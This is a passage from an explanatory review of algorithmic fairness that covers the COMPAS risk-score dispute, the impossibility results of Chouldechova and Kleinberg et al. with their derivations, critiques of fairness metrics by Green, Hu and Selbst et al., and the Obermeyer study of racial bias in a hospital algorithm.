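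Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias, arguing that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups (63% and 59%) and that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates. It also objected to counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants.

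Another part of ProPublica's answer was wrong. It had calculated that a flag was 1.6 times as common among Black defendants who reoffended as among those who did not, and 2.2 times as common for White defendants. It concluded that a flagged White defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant, but its own table shows the opposite. The ratios measure how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, and White defendants started with lower odds.

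Three criminologists unconnected with the company also criticised the investigation. In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, pointed out that the developers had designed these COMPAS scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. They also argued that ProPublica had ignored the accepted way of testing for bias, which descends from Cleary's definition and asks whether a score predicts equally well for each group. By this standard COMPAS did fairly well:

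| COMPAS category | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Flores and colleagues worried that the article would turn policymakers against tools that could help reduce imprisonment. But they considered whether courts should use such tools a matter of social policy, and did not claim that their analysis settled it. The criticism about people awaiting trial also applies to Broward County, which used the scores on them.

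The two sides agreed on most of the numbers. ProPublica looked at people who had not reoffended and counted how many had been flagged, while Northpointe looked at flagged people and counted how many had reoffended. Both used arrests to measure reoffending, but arrests do not capture all crimes. Police in the United States solved 46% of reported violent crimes and 19% of reported property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, every rate in the dispute could be misleading.

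### Why the error rates differed

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that the two findings were connected. An equation that takes only three steps to derive relates four quantities for any group: the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flags that are correct), the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

Take a group of N people, of whom pN will reoffend.

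1. The tool misses a share FNR of the reoffenders and flags the rest, so the number of correct flags is pN × (1 − FNR).

2. Out of every 100 flags, 100 × PPV are correct and 100 × (1 − PPV) are wrong. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, and the number of wrong flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who will not reoffend, which is (1 − p)N. The N cancels out, leaving:

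FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The invented tool that predicts missed court dates has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, but base rates of 50% and 20%. The equation gives:

Group 1: (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.40

Group 2: (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.10

These match the false positive rates in the table. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group has the outcome. Those odds are four times as high in Group 1, so the false positive rate is too.

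Therefore, if two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The one exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, which has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it misses some cases.

For COMPAS, the equation shows that some difference in error rates was unavoidable as long as flags were equally reliable for both groups, but not that it had to be as large as the one ProPublica found. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for White defendants, which the equation breaks down into three ratios multiplied together. Compared with White defendants, Black defendants had 1.63 times the odds of reoffending and 0.85 times as many wrong flags for each correct one, and the tool flagged 1.38 times as large a share of those who reoffended.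 The last ratio depends partly on where Northpointe or a court sets the cut-off.

Chouldechova calculated the effects of equalizing error rates between Black and White defendants. If flags were equally reliable for both groups and the false positive rates also matched, the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with the 28% it actually missed. If both error rates for Black defendants instead equaled those for White defendants, 70% of flags would be correct for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, so the same flag would be stronger evidence against a Black defendant. Chouldechova thought that allowing PPV, the share of flags that are correct, to differ might be the best choice in some cases, and noted that a court could do this by using a different cut-off for each group.

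Chouldechova also calculated how the error rates would affect sentences if a court gave every flagged defendant one year more than every unflagged defendant. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants would serve longer on average than White defendants, by about two and a half months among those who would not reoffend and a little over two months among those who would. So a tool can satisfy predictive parity and still lead to heavier punishment for one group, whether or not its members reoffend. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and limited this analysis to policies under which a flag leads to a harsher penalty. The analysis therefore does not cover probation services that use risk scores to decide who gets extra help.

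### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in the strict sense within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

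Under the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who do not. Calibration implies that the average score in a group equals its base rate p, because among people with any score s, a share s have the outcome. The group's average is also a mixture of x and y, so:

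(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

For the invented court, this gives x = 1 − y in Group 1 and x = ¼(1 − y) in Group 2. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so 1 − y must equal ¼(1 − y). This is possible only if y = 1, which makes x = 0. Everyone who will miss court must therefore score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

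If base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets them, but is useless to a court. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

Demographic parity, which here means equal average scores across groups, also conflicts with the other conditions when base rates differ. If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the averages differ too. Equal averages are also incompatible with the two conditions on x and y, unless people who have the outcome score no higher on average than people who do not.

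Darlington had found a version of this conflict for test scores in 1971. The new proofs do not need his assumptions about correlations or bell-shaped distributions, and they apply to scores produced by any method. Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that a judge who estimates risk without a computer faces the same conflict, so abolishing the tool would not remove it.

The proofs establish that certain statistics cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. As later critics objected, the popular name "impossibility of fairness" overstates this result. Some of the statistics can still be equal, and Hardt and colleagues, for example, showed how to equalise both error rates if calibration is not required. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to recommend which condition to give up, and the choice does not follow from the mathematics.

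## The charge that technical definitions replace political questions, 2018–2019

After the proofs of 2016 and 2017, courts and developers had to decide which fairness conditions to give up. In 2018, at a workshop in Stockholm called "Machine Learning: The Debates", Green and Hu argued that this choice was itself framed wrongly. They said the researchers writing the definitions assumed that fairness has a general definition, a rule or statistical condition that works in any setting, and that any system meeting it is fair.

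### The map and the territory

Some definitions of fairness are rules for making decisions. Dwork and colleagues, for example, require a model to treat similar people similarly. People who accept that rule can still disagree about who counts as similar, as the case of the two college applicants showed, so somebody has to choose. Green and Hu object that the mathematics makes this choice look objective. Their objection is a little unfair to Dwork and colleagues, who wanted the measure of similarity to be public and open to debate. It applies better to anyone who uses such a measure without explaining where it came from.

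Other definitions compare results, such as error rates, across groups. Green and Hu accept researchers computing these figures, and even giving them names like "equal opportunity", but object to treating equal figures as fairness itself. They call both kinds of definition necessary, because impartial procedure and protection from harmful results both matter. They are therefore not asking courts to stop measuring.

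Green and Hu read the impossibility results in the same way. Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and colleagues, had proved that certain statistics cannot all be balanced at once, and Green and Hu say that calling this the impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They worry more about the conclusion people might draw. If no system can be fair, any metric may seem as good as any other, and people may take the theorem to show both that ProPublica was right and that Northpointe was not to blame. Green and Hu think the results show that there are no easy answers, but not that there are no right ones. They do not name anyone who had concluded that one metric is as good as another.

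Researchers who dislike the standard definitions can see the theorems as less of a loss. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) treats them mainly as conflicts between flawed criteria, so a court that abandons one criterion may give up little of value. Green (2021), in *Escaping the "Impossibility of Fairness"*, proposed moving from "formal" to "substantive" algorithmic fairness.

### What a sentence is for

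The main example in the 2018 paper is criminal sentencing. A judge may impose a sentence to prevent the offender from committing more crimes (incapacitation), to deter other people, to rehabilitate the offender, or to deliver just punishment. Only incapacitation has a measure that suits machine learning, which is records of reoffending. A judge who sees a recidivism score may therefore give incapacitation more weight because there is a number for it. If many judges do so, sentencing policy changes, and Green and Hu expected such changes to happen "with neither formal review nor public discussion".

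They offered this as a conjecture, but Virginia had already run something close to a test. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of using a risk score to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From July 2002, judges across the state saw a recommendation for an alternative punishment whenever someone convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence had a low enough score. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

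The score influenced judges, who shifted jail and prison terms from people with low scores to people with high ones. But they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for diversion, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. They also continued to show leniency to young defendants, whom judges have long considered less to blame. Youth raises the score, because young people reoffend more often. After the state adopted the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. According to Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

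The Virginia case therefore supports only part of the conjecture. The score changed sentencing, but the state had openly set the goal behind it. The conflict over age is closer to what Green and Hu feared, since a formula turned a reason for leniency into a reason for jail. Judges largely resisted this change, however.

In Pennsylvania, extensive public discussion changed the design of a sentencing tool but not the legislature's decision to have one. The legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to produce a risk score in 2010. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them strongly opposed. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, describes how the commission removed the most disputed features one by one. For example, it replaced rearrest with reconviction as the target variable after witnesses argued that arrests reflect racial profiling.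 It did not abandon the tool, because staff believed that the law required one. When the tool launched in July 2020, it showed judges only the words "Additional Information" for people with low or high scores. Most of the 15 judges whom Pruss interviewed ignored it. These judges were probably more familiar with such tools than their colleagues, since most of the judges Pruss approached did not take part.

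Green and Hu also worried that if reforms reduced reoffending among Black residents, a model trained on past records would still give them scores that were too high, which could lead to unduly long sentences. Developers can retrain a model on newer records, but when the target is reconviction within three years, even the newest usable records are three years old.

### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, traced the problem to abstraction, a habit that computer scientists learn in their first course. Abstraction means describing part of a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. It makes large programs manageable, but they argued that fairness is a property of a court or a workplace, not of the software alone. They had worked on fairness metrics themselves, and they described five "traps" in such work.

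The framing trap is a failure to include the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a bail tool recommends release for 80% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges overrule a sixteenth of those recommendations in one group and a quarter in the other, they release 75% of the first group and 60% of the second, even though the tool recommended release at equal rates. Pruss reports that something similar happened in Kentucky, where a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities because judges ignored its recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones.

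Programmers also value reusable code, which leads to the portability trap. Selbst and colleagues give the example of moving a hiring tool to a court. In hiring, an applicant the software wrongly rejects loses the chance at the job, while one it wrongly accepts wastes the employer's time on an interview. A developer might therefore equalise wrongful rejections, which are false negatives if "positive" means a good candidate. In a court, "positive" means high risk. The same code would equalise the share of risky people the tool misses and do nothing about the people it wrongly flags, who may go to jail.

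The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture the full meaning of fairness. Feldman and colleagues, for instance, had turned the four-fifths rule into a measure and named it "disparate impact", but in law the ratio is only used to open a case, not to decide it. Other parts of discrimination law do not depend on outcomes. Firing someone because of race is illegal, for example, while firing the same person for another reason may not be. Legislatures, courts and campaigners also contest and change what counts as discrimination, and Selbst and colleagues say that anyone who fixes one version in code takes a side. They do not conclude that mathematics is useless, and neither does *Fair Enough?* (2023), which takes the trap to mean that statistical measures are tools for use within a wider context.

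A new tool can also change the behaviour of the people around it, which is the ripple effect trap. Virginia's risk score for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet incarceration rates and sentences for people convicted of rape fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may make leniency safer for judges by protecting them from blame if the offender commits another crime. This is only a hypothesis, but it seems unlikely that anyone could have predicted the fall by testing the software.

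The solutionism trap is to assume that the solution must be technological. If a county wants fewer people in jail before trial, it could release people charged with nonviolent crimes by default, and would not need risk scores for most of them. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to ask about such alternatives first. But designers do not always have the power to act on the answer, and the paper mentions that Pennsylvania law required a tool.

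Some of these traps call for more measurement. The Kentucky finding compares what judges did with the recommendations for different groups, so an analyst who compared only the recommendations would have missed it. The solutionism trap is different, because comparing defendants by race will not suggest a default rule of release to someone who has not thought of it.

### How a policy question becomes a prediction

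A court can use any of the standard metrics only after someone has made several major decisions. Mitchell and colleagues list them, and the table applies their list to missed court dates.

| Choice | What the county has to settle | What the prediction problem usually assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | How to weigh court attendance, public safety and keeping people out of jail | Better predictions will serve the goal |
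| Population | Whom the police should arrest, and for what | The people arrested are the right people to compare |
| Available decisions | Release, bail, detention, reminders, transport, childcare, or changes for the whole community | Release or detention |
| Outcome | Everything that matters about the result, for defendants and for others | One recorded event, such as a missed date |

More data cannot settle a conflict between goals, and someone who rejects a goal has no reason to accept a model for pursuing it evenly. Predicting a single outcome leaves out things that judges consider, such as whether a defendant looks after children. That outcome also covers only what happens if the court releases the defendant. The usual formulation treats the result of detention as known, although jail may cause someone to lose a job.

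Mitchell and colleagues found three more assumptions in the way researchers add up a model's mistakes, all of them implicit in a table of error rates by race. Researchers count each decision separately, although refusing one member of a family a loan may stop another from repaying theirs. They weigh mistakes of the same kind equally, so refusing a loan for education counts as much as refusing one for a holiday home. They also treat the decisions as if they all happened at once, which ignores how people change their behaviour in response.

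There is little direct evidence of how companies make such choices, but *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) provides some from one company. One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 working in the data science team of a large American company. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

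The team first had to decide what lead quality meant. Some staff thought it depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead was someone to whom the dealer could provide finance. Because dealers had different standards, the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that approval was much more likely above a score of 500, so the task became to predict who scored above 500. For people near that line, the model did little better than chance. Free outside data did not help, the team decided not to pay for better data, and the company later halted the project.

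Under the matching plan, almost everyone who needed a car had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the later cut-off, CarCorp might never have sent anybody below 500 to a dealer, even one who had lent to such people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away. The team never explicitly debated these ethical questions. It changed targets because of missing data, cost and technical difficulty.

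An analyst who tested the final model for equal error rates would have learned how evenly it sorted people above and below a score of 500, but nothing about the plan the team had dropped. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call the gap between what an organisation cares about and what it predicts "target-construct mismatch". Some checks address this gap. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), for example, recommends testing whether a proposed target predicts other, related outcomes. CarCorp could have checked whether scores above 500 were associated with approval at the few dealers that shared their decisions.

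### The argument in premises

None of these papers sets out the central argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Whether an institution treats people justly depends partly on the purpose of its decisions, the alternatives open to it and what it owes each person.
2. A fairness metric takes these three things as fixed. It compares decisions, scores and outcomes across groups, and those figures can be the same in two institutions that differ in purpose, alternatives or obligations.
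3. Two institutions can therefore have the same value on a metric although one of them is just and the other is not.
4. So satisfying the metric cannot establish that an institution is just.

Hardt and colleagues had used the same kind of reasoning in 2016 when they described two lenders whose statistics matched although the causes behind them differed. The argument needs at least one pair of institutions with matching statistics but very different purposes, and the satire *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) supplies one half of an extreme pair. A company's algorithm picks out old and lonely people for drones to collect and turn into food. An audit finds that it selects 44.6% of White men who are not transgender, but only about 1% to 3% of transgender women. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all 30 combinations of race and gender fall between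 41% and 57%, so the system is much more equal and selects far more people. A charity that chose people for free meals at those rates would have an identical table of selection rates. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) revived the satire for language models that developers align with the values of many different groups.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is modest because it applies to every partial test. A fire inspection cannot establish that a town needed the building, but towns still have good reason to inspect buildings. The argument also does not imply that failing a metric is uninformative. When people already agree on the purpose and the alternatives, as they might about offering free rides to court, unequal error rates could be the main issue left to debate.

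The second premise also holds only for the usual metrics. Petersen and Novick's 1976 method assigned a value to each possible result, and an analyst could extend it to compare a risk score with text reminders. The calculation would then include purpose and alternatives. Somebody would still have to choose the values, with no mathematical way to check whether they were right.

### Defenders who never claimed that metrics were enough

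Many defenders of metrics already accept the conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues write that mathematical formalism cannot solve these problems on its own. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) compares groups to look for signs of structural injustice, which it expects to find almost everywhere, and does not treat a good result as proof of justice. The practical guide *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) warns that metrics have limited scope, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses COMPAS to teach students that such problems may have no clear-cut mathematical solution. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls algorithmic fairness necessary but not sufficient for justice, which is compatible with all four steps.

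The claims in the best-known early papers had been careful too. Dwork and colleagues called their work local, Hardt and colleagues recommended their criterion as a diagnostic, and Chouldechova denied that fairness was a statistical concept. The two assumptions that Green and Hu attributed to the field are therefore hard to find in these papers, although titles containing "fairness" and "equality of opportunity" encouraged the misunderstanding.

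People who defend a metric without claiming that it is sufficient for fairness can still go wrong when they use it to decide what to do. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, examines a study by Dutta and colleagues of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and equal opportunity. Dutta and colleagues showed mathematically that a developer can improve both by collecting more information about the disadvantaged group, while leaving the other group's data and results as they are. Cooper accepts the mathematics but objects to the advice, because it means more surveillance of people whom governments and companies already watch more closely, a harm the metric does not measure. Dutta and colleagues could make this mistake without believing that equal opportunity was all there is to justice, simply by recommending a step because it improved the metric. Cooper allows that the extra data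 might be tolerable in health care, so the objection is a reason to judge each case rather than to reject the method.

The critics also make an empirical claim, that institutions treat a passed metric as settling whether a system is fair. Selbst and colleagues borrow the term "rhetorical closure" from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker for what happens when people declare a problem solved and move on. They fear that designers will redefine fairness as something a computer can calculate, then assume that any system that passes the calculation is fair. The argument set out in premises cannot show that this happens, because it would be just as valid if every judge and manager understood the limits of metrics. Only evidence about how institutions behave, for example after a bias audit, can test the claim.

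The papers of 2018 and 2019 contain little evidence that technical definitions replaced political questions. Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias by citing a metric that its tool passed, but it was defending its own product, and ProPublica had based the charge on a metric that the tool failed. At CarCorp the ethical questions went undiscussed, but a fairness metric played no part in that. A closer case is Pennsylvania, where reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the state's sentencing tool for validity, accuracy and fairness in 2019. Their projections assumed that judges would follow the tool completely. The commission accepted two of their recommendations, including dropping a scale for violent crime that produced too many false positives, and voted to adopt the tool later that year. But the legislature had ordered a tool nine years earlier, so the review can hardly have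 settled the matter.

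## The reply that simple metrics expose assumptions and inform policy, 2016–2026

Green and Hu argued in 2018 that the mathematics of fairness hides value judgements. The computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian had already tried to use mathematics to expose such judgements in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They asked what someone has to believe about the world before a particular definition of fairness makes sense. Other researchers later argued that metrics can also help people prove discrimination and change policy, even though no metric can make an institution just.

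### Two worldviews

Suppose a college wants students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal. It cannot observe grit, so it asks applicants to describe themselves in a survey. Friedler and colleagues distinguish between the true traits the college cares about (the "construct space"), the data it records (the "observed space") and the decisions it makes (the "decision space"). Each space is a set of people or outcomes with a distance between each pair, as in Dwork and colleagues' similarity rule.

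Nobody can observe the construct space, so a designer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. "What you see is what you get" means applicants' records differ about as much as their true traits do. "We're all equal" means that the true traits have nearly the same distribution in every group, although individuals differ. If two groups' recorded scores differ widely, someone who holds this view concludes that the recording process distorted them. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for Black test-takers.

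Demographic parity follows from "we're all equal". Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give a shorter derivation than the original. Let T = 1 mean that someone truly has the trait that matters, whatever the records show. Yeom and Tschantz object to "disparity amplification", which occurs when decisions differ between groups by more than the true trait does. To avoid it, a yes/no tool must satisfy:

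|P(D = 1 | G = 1) − P(D = 1 | G = 2)| ≤ |P(T = 1 | G = 1) − P(T = 1 | G = 2)|

If the groups are equal in the true trait, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must also be zero, which is demographic parity.

If the records are accurate, the right-hand side is the difference between the recorded base rates, and a tool that satisfies equalised odds stays within this limit. Suppose that in both groups the tool flags a share a of the people who have the outcome and a share b of those who do not. It then flags a share pa + (1 − p)b of a group with base rate p. The flag rates therefore differ by (a − b) times the difference in base rates, which cannot be larger than the difference in base rates.

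Predictive parity sets no such limit. If the invented court tool flagged only five people in Group 2, three of them correctly, 60% of its flags in each group would still be correct. But the flag rates would differ by 49.5 percentage points, even though the base rates differ by only 30.

The tool's flag rates of 50% and 20% match the recorded base rates. Someone who trusts the records will find no amplification, but someone who believes the groups are equal will object to the whole 30-point gap.

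The court's records cannot settle this disagreement. Suppose the court counts a date as missed only when a judge issues an arrest warrant. The recorded rates of 50% and 20% might be right. But the records would be the same if half of each group missed court without a good excuse, and judges issued warrants for all of those people in Group 1 but only 40% of them in Group 2. To tell which happened, the court would need other evidence, such as a separate review of people's excuses.

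"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim, which no evidence could refute. A college might accept that one group is less prepared on average, blame this on worse schools, and decide not to hold it against applicants. Friedler and colleagues treat both readings as one assumption because the mathematics is the same, but the policies may differ. The college can replace a misleading test, but if the schools left applicants less prepared, it may also have to teach them what they missed.

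Yeom and Tschantz later proposed intermediate worldviews, with a parameter for how biased the records are, because they think neither of the original two is likely to be true in practice. Someone who believed that 10 points of the court's 30-point gap were real would accept a gap of up to 10 points in the flag rates, but the 10-point figure cannot be determined from the records either.

Friedler and colleagues had also concluded that people who trust the records should use rules about individuals, and people who believe the groups are equal should compare groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) rejects this pairing because someone who trusts the records can just as well ask for calibration, which compares groups.

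In a 2021 revision, Friedler and colleagues separated the outcome a decision-maker cares about, such as success at college, from the one it records, such as first-year grades. Error rates and calibration both use recorded outcomes, so the proofs that these metrics conflict are valid for those outcomes. They apply to the true outcomes only if the recorded outcomes reflect the true ones accurately.

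### Four roles for computing

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) addressed critics who wanted structural reform. They agreed that technology cannot solve injustice, but argued that computing can support reform as a diagnostic, a formaliser, a rebuttal and a synecdoche. They also described how each role could go wrong.

Computing can serve as a diagnostic by measuring a problem. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that several commercial facial analysis systems performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements to their systems, and after more research and campaigning, several American cities banned the police from using facial recognition. Abebe and colleagues call definitions of fairness "diagnostics first and foremost". But people may start to treat the measure as a target. Some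 employers, for example, enforce the four-fifths rule strictly and overlook other kinds of discrimination. A diagnosis may also change nothing. Governments can know the extent of homelessness, for instance, and still lack the will to deal with it.

Computing acts as a formaliser because programmers have to specify inputs and a goal, which other people can then dispute. A social worker, by contrast, can act in "the best interests of the child" without defining them. Bail law is concerned with defendants who may flee or commit violence, but some risk tools predict any missed appointment, including those of people who had no transport or mistook the time. These tools therefore exaggerate the danger.

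People who agree on a broad aim may still disagree about specific goals. Abebe and colleagues studied subsidies for households at risk of a sudden loss of income. A government could minimise the number of households that get into serious trouble, or minimise the risk to the worst-off household. In some cases, the two goals put households in exactly opposite orders of priority. Abebe and colleagues concede that developers may make such choices in private, or choose whatever goal suits the data they already have, as happened at CarCorp.

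Rebuttal means showing what technology cannot do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to use an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. Computing researchers told the agency that no method could assess this reliably, and it later dropped the plan. Abebe and colleagues also count the proofs of 2016 and 2017 as rebuttals, because the proofs show that a better risk score will not remove every disparity. But complaints about accuracy can encourage people to improve a tool that they should perhaps abandon. Nabil Hassein pointed out that making facial recognition equally accurate for all races is very different from restricting its use by the police.

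Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes three automated systems in American public services, but its main concern is poverty. The systems serve as a synecdoche, a part that stands for the whole. Abebe and colleagues think the book reached many people who would not have read one on poverty policy. However, readers may blame the software and overlook the policy.

These examples show that measurement can contribute to reform, but not how often it does. For facial recognition, it is hard to separate the effect of the research from that of the campaigning.

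### Proving discrimination

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that formalisation can make discrimination easier to prove. A gap in hiring rates does not show why an employer preferred some applicants to others, and managers may lie about their reasons or not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one detail of an application, rerun the algorithm and see whether the result changes.

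The investigator can also examine which outcome the developers chose to predict, which information they used and which past cases they trained on, and then work out how much each choice contributed to the gap. The rest of the gap may come from earlier differences, for example because some applicants went to worse schools.

All this requires access to the algorithm, which ProPublica did not have when it audited COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to store their training data and other records, and to let investigators experiment with the algorithm. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

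The method helps less with structural discrimination. If an investigator traces a hiring gap to unequal schools, a court may clear the employer, but the schools remain unequal.

### The hospital algorithm

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually good access to a commercial algorithm. American health systems use it to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. According to industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

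The researchers studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

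The difference came from the target variable. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. The algorithm did not use race, but by predicting costs it underestimated the needs of people who received less care.

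To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, stopping when the next pair of patients were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This does not mean that a better algorithm would select 46.5% Black patients. The simulation relied on patients' actual health, which no algorithm can predict perfectly, and it never gave a place to a sick White patient from below the cut-off. Another experiment is a better guide. The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different targets, and looked at the patients above the 97th percentile of each:

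| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of the illness.

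Doctors had corrected very little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

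### Why both sides cite the study

The study supports defenders of metrics because comparing groups revealed the problem, and changing the target removed most of it without first making access to health care equal. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that biases of this kind "are fixable".

Critics emphasise why the costs differed. Benjamin (2019), in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, imagines Henrietta Lacks, a Black cancer patient of the 1950s, going to a hospital that uses such a tool. Because hospitals have usually spent less on Black patients, the tool underestimates the care she needs. The hospital discharges her, and her health quickly gets worse. Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* follows Benjamin in treating the bias as a new form of the structural racism in American health care.

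These readings are compatible, and the figures partly support each. A metric did reveal the problem, but the usual ones would not have. The algorithm was roughly calibrated for cost, its recorded target. Demographic parity would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. The impact ratio for White patients was about 63%, so an auditor relying on the four-fifths rule would have suspected discrimination against them.

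Neither worldview fits this case. The cost records did not accurately reflect illness, and the groups were not equally ill, since Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.2. The researchers did not have to assume either worldview because they had a separate measure of health.

Courts have no such measure of crime, only records of arrests and convictions. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that a model may then do better if it uses less information. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences per arrest, but the police are more likely to arrest them again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest, but makes its predictions of crime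 worse if neighbourhood has little to do with offending.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one of them without past costs or demographic details. At every programme size they tried, this simpler model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients. They could check this because the data included health. For crime, they had to simulate reoffending, and whether it was better to leave out the neighbourhood depended on how they assumed it was connected with offending.

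### Diagnosing without enforcing

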